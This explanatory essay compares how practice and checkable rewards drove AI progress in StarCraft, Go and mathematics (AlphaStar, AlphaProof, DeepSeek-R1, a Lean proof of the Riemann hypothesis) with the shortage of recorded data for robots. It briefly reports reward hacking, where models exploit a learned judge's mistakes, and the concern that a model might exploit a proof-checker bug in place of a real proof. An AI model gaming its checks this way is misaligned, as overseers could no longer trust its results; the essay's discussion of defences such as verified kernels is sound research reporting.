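Training took 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once for each of the 12 agents. If those matches ran at the speed people play, each agent got about 1,900 years of practice. A rough check based on the number of steps the training computers processed gives 1,100 to 2,200 years. The figure for the early version of AlphaStar was at most 200 years. The next table compares the programs on one scale, assuming a human game takes an hour in Go or chess and ten minutes in StarCraft. The AlphaZero counts come from the first version of its paper, by Silver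 and colleagues.

| Program | Games | Training time | Years for a person practising ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 1,300 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days | 7,900 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 5,800 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 12,000 |
| AlphaStar, early version (one agent) | Up to about 10 million | 14 days | Up to 480 |
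| AlphaStar, final version (one agent) | About 100 million (estimate) | 44 days | 4,600 (estimate) |

The final AlphaStar reached the top league in anonymous games on the official server, playing all three races. Its ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the race. The researchers calculated a rating of 6,334 for Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with them. This puts AlphaStar at about the level of one good professional, a much weaker result than in Go. Opponents also could not study it over repeated games for habits to exploit.

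### Did AlphaStar win by clicking faster?

AlphaStar had already become famous for matches played under looser conditions. In December 2018 an early version beat Wünsch 5–0, then beat Grzegorz Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, by the same score. Unlike a person, it could take in every visible part of the map at once without moving a camera. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gave its average speed as about 280 actions a minute, lower than either opponent's, and credited the wins to better decisions.

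Critics replied that an average speed hides short bursts. Aleksi Pietikäinen counted over 1,000 actions a minute during five-second stretches, according to a summary in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*. He suspected that AlphaStar had learned to click needlessly by imitating human players and that DeepMind had loosened its speed limits to allow this, Boing Boing reported. His explanation of DeepMind's reasons is a guess, but the bursts were real. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's useful actions sometimes came faster than either professional's.

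Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, got lower counts from the recordings, but they still supported the critics. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds averaged 495 actions a minute and Komincz's averaged 615. But Komincz's came early on, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and a building, while AlphaStar's came in battle, with every action accurate. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, and AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions. He concluded that speed had substantially influenced the match, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics did.

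DeepMind changed the conditions for the final version. Its second *AlphaStar* announcement, in October 2019, lists a camera view like a person's, a cap of 22 actions in any five seconds, and play with all three races instead of one. Wünsch judged the new conditions fair, but he was not neutral, since he co-authored the paper.

The AlphaStar paper tested how much the agent depended on speed by changing the cap on its actions. Halving the cap barely changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing it lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because the agent then concentrated on fine control of its units at the expense of strategy. These tests pitted AlphaStar against other programs on one map, so they do not measure how much speed helped against people, but they make it unlikely that the final version owed its rank to acting very fast.

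Capping AlphaStar's actions does not remove all of its advantage, because it never misclicks when it orders a unit to a spot on the map. It had to learn which orders to give, but the game moved the units, much as a person placed AlphaGo's stones.

### What happened without the human games

AlphaStar had a perfect simulator, an automatic score and centuries of play, which is nearly everything it should have needed if cheap practice made the difference, but its developers still thought human games essential. DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. Vinyals and colleagues tested this by adding the human data back one piece at a time. On their scale, a player that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in opponents score 418 on "very easy" and 603 on "elite".

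| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no practice | 936 |
| Practice that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with human openings as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent did worse than the "very easy" opponent. Starting from an agent trained to imitate human games fixed that, but practice then added only 84 points. Most of the benefit of practice appeared once the agent was also penalised for departing from human play. Human games were therefore useful throughout training, because they kept the agent practising worthwhile strategies.

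The test does not prove that self-play from scratch must fail in StarCraft. It used one map and one pairing of races, and stopped after 10 billion steps, which is about two days of training at the full run's pace. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, has said that an early version learned by self-play alone to beat the built-in opponents with basic strategies. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game *Dota 2*, beat a professional team without imitating human games, but its developers helped it in other ways. They simplified some of the rules, wrote parts of its behaviour by hand and designed rewards for it to earn during the game, so that it did not have to learn from the final result alone.

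Imitating human games left AlphaStar well short of the top, in the top 16% of players, and 44 days of practice then took it to the top 0.2%. At ten minutes a game, the 971,000 human recordings come to about 18 years of play, roughly a hundredth of what each agent then played in the league. This fairly small set of human examples made the far larger amount of practice productive. A robot that learns only from demonstrations is in the same position as AlphaStar after imitation but before the league.

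## The same case in mathematics, and the part played by human text

Mathematics has no opponent, so a program cannot practice by playing copies of itself. Instead, it can practice on a large stock of problems that people have written down, and a computer can grade its attempts in two ways. Learning also starts from a different point than in Go, because the AI systems that now prove new theorems grew out of models pretrained on huge amounts of human writing. Some researchers think this writing matters more than the practice.

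### Checking an answer and checking a proof

One short competition problem is to find the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n. The answer is 6.

The simpler check compares a solution's final number with 6 and ignores the reasoning. A solver who gets 6 for n = 2 and 24 for n = 3, then guesses 6 from those two cases, passes without showing anything about n = 4.

A full argument starts by factoring n³ − n into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of the three is even and one is a multiple of 3, so 6 always divides the product. No larger number divides it for every n, because the product is 6 when n = 2.

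For a computer to check that argument, somebody has to write it in a language with exact rules, such as Lean. The claim becomes:

`IsGreatest {d : ℤ | ∀ n : ℤ, d ∣ n^3 - n} 6`

In words, 6 is the greatest integer d that divides n³ − n for every integer n. The proof has to show that 6 always divides n³ − n and that no larger integer does. The guesser could prove the second part using n = 2, but Lean would reject an argument for the first part based on two examples, since they do not cover every n. Every proof has to pass Lean's kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as the small trusted component at the centre of the system. Checking is fast enough that one recent kernel gets through the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

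Lean checks the proof, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof.

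To check a proof, a proof checker needs only the theorem's statement, not a known answer. It can therefore check the first proof of a theorem that no one had been able to prove, much as the rules of Go can score a game unlike any that people have played. Once someone has written a problem in Lean, it has the same four properties as Go, including known rules and an instant reset.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with the learning method behind AlphaZero. The company announced it in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the details in *Nature* in November 2025.

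The first difficulty was a shortage of practice material, because people had written very little in Lean. DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean. DeepMind gave it about a million problems, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that it produced 80 million Lean problems from them. Even a mistranslated problem can be useful, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

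The search works much as it does in Go, with a list of claims still to prove in place of the board position and a proof step in place of a move. After each step, Lean computes exactly what remains to be proved. In the n³ − n problem, a sensible first step splits the claim into its two parts, and setting n = 2 then finishes one of them. Whenever the search found a complete proof, DeepMind used it to train the language model that suggests the steps, so later searches had better suggestions and could solve harder problems.

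In self-play, a Go program faces an opponent at its own level. AlphaProof needed another way to find problems of the right difficulty, and the wide range of the translated problems helped. During the Olympiad, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them until it could solve the original. A variation on the n³ − n problem might ask only about even n.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school students. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the programs scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. They had easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took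 up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Practice on questions with known answers

The cruder check was enough for a great deal of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a language model on problems in ordinary language, without Lean or human-written solutions to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, the first model trained this way.

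For each question the model writes 16 solutions. A program scores each one on whether the final answer is right, and adds a reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. Each solution i then gets a score relative to its group, calculated from the rewards r as in *ReCal-VLA*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here std is the standard deviation. When only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it scores about +3.87 and the others about −0.26, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one.

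Training adjusts the model to increase the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the model's current probability of writing solution i, divided by its probability of doing so when it wrote that solution. Raising ρᵢ for a good solution increases the total only until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε, where the clip function cuts off any further gain. This stops one lucky batch from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the weight of D in the total.

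AlphaStar's training also penalized drifting from a reference model, but that reference was a fixed model trained to imitate human players. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference every 400 steps with the latest version of R1-Zero, so the penalty did not permanently tie the model to the way people write solutions.

The training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. The test was the 2024 AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number. The pretrained model solved 15.6% of the problems before this training and 77.9% after it, and the second score is higher than the average human entrant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work without being shown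 how.

DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge the reasoning because, in its experience, models trained at length against such a judge learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. A check that compares two numbers gives the model much less to exploit.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

A year after AlphaProof's silver, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold, according to *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by the investment firm Wing VC. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Harmonic's Aristotle reached the same level with proofs in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for American university students. AxiomProver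 solved 8 of them before the contest ended, according to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

Contests soon stopped being a useful test. By January 2026 AI systems had helped to prove several open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. According to the same article, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, in September and released hundreds of results at once in October.

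The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, governs how regularly prime numbers are spread. On 12 August 2026 it was still open, and Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, reported only that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had made progress on a related question. A hundred days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year.

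Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years when Alpöge published one as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had already vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several independently written kernels then accepted the proof. One of them took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

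Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran his own checks within a day, and all passed. His draft explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen unproved intermediate claims. A shorter, 76,000-line version of the Lean proof followed three days later and also passed.

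People still have to check that a Lean statement expresses the intended theorem, and for some theorems this is a lot of work. When the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

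The checker can also have bugs. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, which raised the worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing a proof. Breitner had not seen any model attempt this unprompted, but he still built a kernel with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. It was one of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof.

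Proof checkers do not account for the whole record. A Lean check in November does not establish that Lean was used to train the model. More than 400 of OpenAI's 722 October papers came with no Lean code, and only three had been retracted by mid-November. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who all work with Lean, consider AI remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally" (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). So models have learned to write sound proofs in ordinary prose, where no program can check every line. Either practice on problems with known answers carries over to proofs, or much of the skill came from somewhere else.

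### Do easily checked tasks get solved first?

Wei bases his verifier's law on the observation that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only seconds to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

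People can make answers easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing a good set of tests for a computer program. Lean required a great deal of this preparation, since its users spent years writing Mathlib before any AI could prove much with it.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Karpathy similarly says that verifiability best predicts which work AI will take on, because it determines how far an AI can practise. Mathematics in 2026 fits both predictions well. The Riemann hypothesis is close to an ideal case, because a proof would be extremely hard to find but quick to check.

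Wei's other evidence is weaker. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all of these are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to check would have difficulty becoming popular. If researchers mostly publish scores on checkable tasks, then most of the tasks on which AI visibly succeeds will be checkable, whether or not checking helped it learn.

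### How much came from pretraining

A competing interpretation is that reinforcement learning adds little new ability and instead makes the model use its existing ability more reliably. Before any reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's pretrained model could already solve 15.6% of contest problems, and it had learned to do so entirely from human text.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by allowing models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

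Suppose a base model, one that has only had pretraining, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

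Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On every mathematics benchmark tested, the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

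A model with 128 attempts could sometimes hit the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school word problems. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of these, and for 24 it had at least one sound line of reasoning. The trained model had sound reasoning for 23 out of 25. The researchers found the same pattern on programming tasks, where guessing almost never works because the code has to pass a set of tests.

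The study is good evidence about the models it covers, which were fairly small and mostly practised on school and contest problems. It left open whether much more training would change the result. It also credits the base model with solving a problem if one attempt in 128 is right, but that is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt, which again requires a checker.

DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning and another to imitate solutions written by the full-sized R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retells the first version of DeepSeek's report, says the first copy scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME and the second 72.6%. Yue and colleagues similarly found that imitating a stronger model let a smaller one solve problems that had been out of its reach. Checking still contributed indirectly to the second copy's score,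 because R1 had become a good teacher partly through millions of checked attempts.

In reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what a base model can do, gives the model a teacher's help on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. In three families of models, this raised the success rate both on a single attempt and within 256 attempts. So training with an automatic check does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But the new ideas seem to have come from the teacher, which supports much of Yue's argument.

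Making a model more dependable also matters because the chance of an error grows with the length of a proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the proof without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries. At 99.99% per step, it will succeed about nine times in ten. A model could have learned every technique in a proof from human text and still have no practical chance of completing it without the extra reliability.

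The research results of 2026 settle only part of this dispute. They rule out the crudest version of the text explanation, that models repeat solutions they have seen, because no one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to repeat. They don't show how much pretraining and practice each contributed, since the strongest models have had a great deal of both. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, neither AlphaProof nor R1-Zero started from random moves. In this respect mathematics resembles StarCraft II more than Go, because people's recorded work brought the model to a level where practice was effective.

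### Writing, law and other work without an automatic check

If automatic checking drives progress, AI should have improved more slowly at work that no program can mark. DeepSeek's models offer a small test of this. R1-Zero, which practised only on problems a program could check, was limited at writing and at answering open questions. For the full R1, the company added example conversations and a neural network trained to predict which of two responses is more helpful. An earlier DeepSeek model had labelled the 66,000 pairs of responses used to train that network.

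*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used the judge for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero against the answer check for 10,400 steps. An expert quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that people's preferences about text are subjective and so make an imperfect reward.

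This shows that practice is harder to get in such work, but not that progress has been slower, which depends on how progress is measured. The order in which the skills arrived counts against the theory. Language models could write fluent letters and essays well before they could solve Olympiad problems, and they learned to do so from pretraining, without anything to check their prose. But measured by progress since 2024, mathematics is far ahead. In 28 months, AI went from a silver medal in a school contest to the most famous open problem in the subject.

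But writing has no such series of increasingly hard problems that would make a similar advance obvious. Readers can say which of two stories they prefer, and a model may win more of those votes each year, but the votes don't measure how far it still is from a first-rate novelist. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This may well be true, but it is hard to test because nobody has a score for wedding planning.

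Only some legal work is easy to check. A multiple-choice law exam has an answer key, and a program can check whether a case cited in a brief exists, but not whether the brief would persuade a judge. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later. A fair test of Wei's law would compare the same models' progress on the checkable and uncheckable parts of the same job.

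Checking whether a robot has folded a shirt is more like marking a mathematics exam than judging a contract. But robots have no equivalent of the human text that R1-Zero's base model learned from, which enabled it to score 15.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam before reinforcement learning began.

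## The case that robots lack recorded experience

Robot developers have had to record hand movements themselves, usually one demonstration at a time. According to this explanation, robots lag mainly because there are still few of these recordings, and they should catch up as developers make more. AlphaGo Zero doesn't fit this view well, because it learned from practice alone, but AlphaStar and the mathematics models both started from records of what people had done.

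### Recording and copying one towel fold

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, used 50 demonstrations to train a two-armed robot, Cobot Magic, to fold a towel. To record demonstrations, an operator commonly moves a matching pair of arms by hand, and the robot's arms copy the motion. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares this to puppeteering. Each attempt yields a few minutes of video and the position of every motor throughout.

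A two-minute fold recorded at 30 readings a second gives 3,600 moments to learn from. Ma and colleagues describe the movement at each one with 16 numbers, eight for each arm. Three give the hand's position, four its orientation and one how far the gripper is open. One demonstration therefore contains 57,600 numbers, plus the images and a written instruction.

The model has to predict the next 32 movements from the current images. People fold towels in more than one way, so a model that learns to give a single best guess may blend their methods. If half the operators start with the left corner and half with the right, the average of their movements takes the gripper to the middle of the edge, where there is no corner to pick up. Many recent models avoid this by learning to turn random numbers into one plausible movement. One of them, Physical Intelligence's π0, joins a model pretrained on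 images and text to a second network that generates movements, as TWIML AI's *π0* (2025) explains.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, gives the recipe. In training, a program mixes the recorded movement a with random noise n:

x = t·n + (1 − t)·a

Here t, between 0 and 1, sets the share of noise. The network receives x, t and the camera images, and learns to predict the difference n − a. Suppose the recorded gripper opening a is 0.2, the noise n is 1.0 and t is 0.5. The mixture x is then 0.6, and the network should predict 0.8. Subtracting half of 0.8 from the mixture recovers the recorded 0.2. A working robot has no recorded movement to mix in, so the network starts from pure noise and uses the images to remove it. Different batches of noise may lead to the left corner or the right, but few should lead to the middle.

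The operator can see the towel but usually can't feel it. The robotics company Generalist blames the slow, halting movements in teleoperated recordings on this missing sense of force, delays and poor views. A policy trained to copy those recordings learns the hesitation too. The recordings also lack touch data from the robot's fingers.

Many recordings are never used for training. If an operator drops a towel, a policy that imitates the recording may learn to drop it too, so developers usually discard failed and clumsy attempts. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from a method that can use low-quality recordings. *GE-Act 2.0* uses failures by dividing the work between two networks. The first predicts what the cameras should see next, and the second works out which movement would change the current view into the predicted one. Failed attempts can train the second network because the movement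 that dropped the towel did produce the images that followed.

### Why small mistakes grow

The longer a folding task or a proof is, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. If each movement in a fold succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of getting through 100 movements without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and over 3,600 movements it is practically zero.

That calculation treats every movement as equally risky, but for a policy trained only to copy demonstrations, the risk rises after the first mistake. Suppose the gripper closes two centimetres short of the corner and drags a crease across the towel. Skilled operators rarely make that crease, so the 50 demonstrations may contain no example of handling it, and the next movement is also more likely to be wrong.

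Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Take a task with T steps, in which every spoiled step costs 1, and a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and that mistake can spoil the step and all the later ones. The expected cost is therefore at most

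ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than εT², the form in which people usually quote the result. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is about 5 spoiled steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, it would be 0.1. Making the task twice as long raises the 5 to about 20.

This is a worst case, and many mistakes with a towel are easy to undo. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in which the policy acts and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. If mistakes are recoverable, the total error then grows only in proportion to T. But the expert has to keep correcting the policy, which takes more of the human time that was already scarce. AlphaGo Zero got the same benefit without human correction, because its own bad moves produced the positions it trained on.

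Developers can also reduce the number of decisions. In simulated tests, the policy from Ma and colleagues carries out 24 of its 32 predicted movements before looking again. If the robot makes 30 movements a second, a two-minute fold then takes 150 predictions, and if each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 22%. But the robot cannot react to a slipping towel until it next looks, up to 0.8 seconds later.

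### How fast demonstrations accumulate

Google researchers used 13 robots over 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a robot model they published in 2022.

| | Amount | Hours | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, demonstrations from 13 robots | 130,000 | 12,400 | 10.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, games in its first run | 4.9 million | 72 | 68,000 |

AlphaGo Zero produced games about 6,500 times as fast as the RT-1 robots produced demonstrations. That figure includes nights and weekends, when the operators were presumably not working. If they worked a 40-hour week, the robots together produced about 44 demonstrations an hour, and the ratio falls to around 1,500. Matching AlphaGo Zero's rate would still have taken some 20,000 robots, each with an operator.

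A demonstration is also more useful than an early self-play game, because it shows a person doing the task, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. That advantage is temporary, because after three days AlphaGo Zero was learning from games between players stronger than any human, while RT-1's demonstrations probably didn't become more skilful over time.

### The "100,000-year data gap"

In August 2025, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings contained about one year of data.

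The conversion, which he credits to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, divides the amount of data by the speed at which people take it in. At an assumed 250 words a minute without a break, a person would read 131 million words a year. In 100,000 years that makes 13 trillion words, roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model in 2024. Images add viewing time in the same way. Robot data needs no conversion because it is already measured in hours. π0's developers reported about 10,000 hours of it, which is 1.1 years at 8,760 hours a year.

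Goldberg accepts that models trained on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon. He jokes that at this rate one will arrive in 100,000 years. He doubts two of the proposed shortcuts, simulation and internet video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he considers it extremely difficult to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images.

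The gap would be much smaller if the comparison used units of data instead of time, though neither measures how much a model learns. A year of robot recording at 30 readings a second contains about 950 million readings, so 13 trillion words is only about 14,000 times as many. But neighbouring readings are nearly identical, because a hand barely moves in a thirtieth of a second, whereas each new word usually adds information.

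It is also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of recorded experience. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned to write fluent paragraphs from 40 gigabytes of text, which a person could read in about 50 years, assuming six characters a word. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from roughly 1,700 years' worth of reading and was good enough to sell. Models trained on the full 100,000 years also learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages, most of which a laundry robot doesn't need. Robot models like π0 also start from networks pretrained on web images and text, so they don't need demonstrations to learn what a towel is.

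The variety of the data matters as well as the number of hours. Goldberg's company Ambi Robotics had collected 22 years of data from package-sorting robots by the time he wrote, but he didn't think this closed the gap, because a general-purpose robot needs data from many different tasks, objects and places.

### Filming people instead of robots

Since then, developers have turned to egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of a person doing a task. People can record it by wearing a camera at work or while cooking, without a robot or an operator.

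To train a robot on the video, a developer first has to turn hands into something like robot commands. Ma and colleagues use the wrist's position and orientation for the arm, and the distance d between thumb and index finger for the gripper:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

The result, g, is limited to values between 0 and 1. If a hand measures 1 cm when closed and 9 cm when open, a 3 cm pinch on a towel's hem becomes a gripper opening of 0.25.

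Much of the raw video is unusable. Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours and kept 50,000, after removing clips where the hands were hidden, the tracking jumped or the person was idle for long stretches. About 41,000 of the remaining hours came from internet video with estimated wrist positions. Goldberg's doubts about internet video now look too strong, at least for wrist movements.

Training a model to predict the estimated hand movements greatly improved its results in one test. Ma and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 hours of footage. The first predicted only future video, while the second also predicted hand movements for about half of the footage. After both had learned from the same robot demonstrations, the first succeeded in 13.0% of simulated trials with unfamiliar backgrounds and the second in 34.8%.

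The datasets have grown quickly. *EgoDex* (2025) described its 829 hours of hand-tracked video as the largest collection of its kind in May 2025. Nine months later, *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours, and in August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model trained on over a million hours. The newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* also lists 53,000 hours for JD's JoyAI-RA 0.5 and, for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 100,000 hours that people recorded with hand-held grippers.

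Generalist pretrained its GEN-0 and GEN-1 models on data from people wearing cheap recording devices, and none of it came from robots, according to the company's April 2026 announcement of GEN-1. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, can give the impression that the data came from robots, because it describes 270,000 hours of "real-world manipulation trajectories" and mentions the company's "robot data operations".

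The table converts these datasets into years of 8,760 hours. Dyna gives 170 years for DYNA-2 because it counts only waking hours. The last column divides Goldberg's 100,000 years by each dataset's length in years.

| Data | Hours | Years | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots** | | | |
| π0 (2024) | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 times |
| *GE-Act 2.0*, including some simulation and other sources | 30,000 | 3.4 | 29,000 times |
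| **People** | | | |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 | 2.4 | 42,000 times |
| Ma and colleagues | 50,000 | 5.7 | 18,000 times |
| JoyAI-RA 0.5, human part | 53,000 | 6.1 | 17,000 times |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 times |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 times |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 times |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 times |

If only robot data counts, the gap has narrowed just threefold or so since Goldberg's estimate. If human video counts in full, the gap has narrowed more than a hundredfold, and GEN-1 had about as many years of hand movements as GPT-2 had of text. The size of the gap therefore now depends mostly on how useful an hour of human video is for training a robot.

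Forecasts from these figures vary widely with the assumed growth rate. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, and at that rate it would take about 1,700 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. If the largest dataset instead doubled every year, starting from DYNA-2's million hours, it would reach that size in about ten years.

### Does more data make robots better?

Most researchers first measure prediction error, or how far a model's predicted movements are from what the person or robot really did. Zheng and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video and tested them on 2,000 clips they had held back. The error L fell almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data D:

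L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln D

The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then drop below zero before 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours, in which case each doubling of D lowers the error by about 0.002. Even so, the line would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before that.

*HumanScale* (2026) found a similar trend from 100 to 5,000 hours in a harder test, which required models to predict a robot's movements after some training on robot data. The trend held both for tasks in the robot data and for new ones. Generalist fits a different curve to GEN-0, L = (D_c/D)^α, where L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants. Every doubling of D cuts the error by the same percentage, so the curve never falls below zero, however much data is added. The company also found that models with a billion weights stopped benefiting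 from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving.

A model with low prediction error can still fail to fold a towel, because mistakes compound once the robot acts on its own predictions. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained each model further on robot demonstrations of five tasks, such as rolling up a shirt and unscrewing a bottle cap, then tested it on the robot. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include credit for partial progress, so a robot that picks up a single card but never sorts it gets 0.5.

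*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased the human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. On four tasks with a real robot, its measures of complete and partial success both improved at every step.

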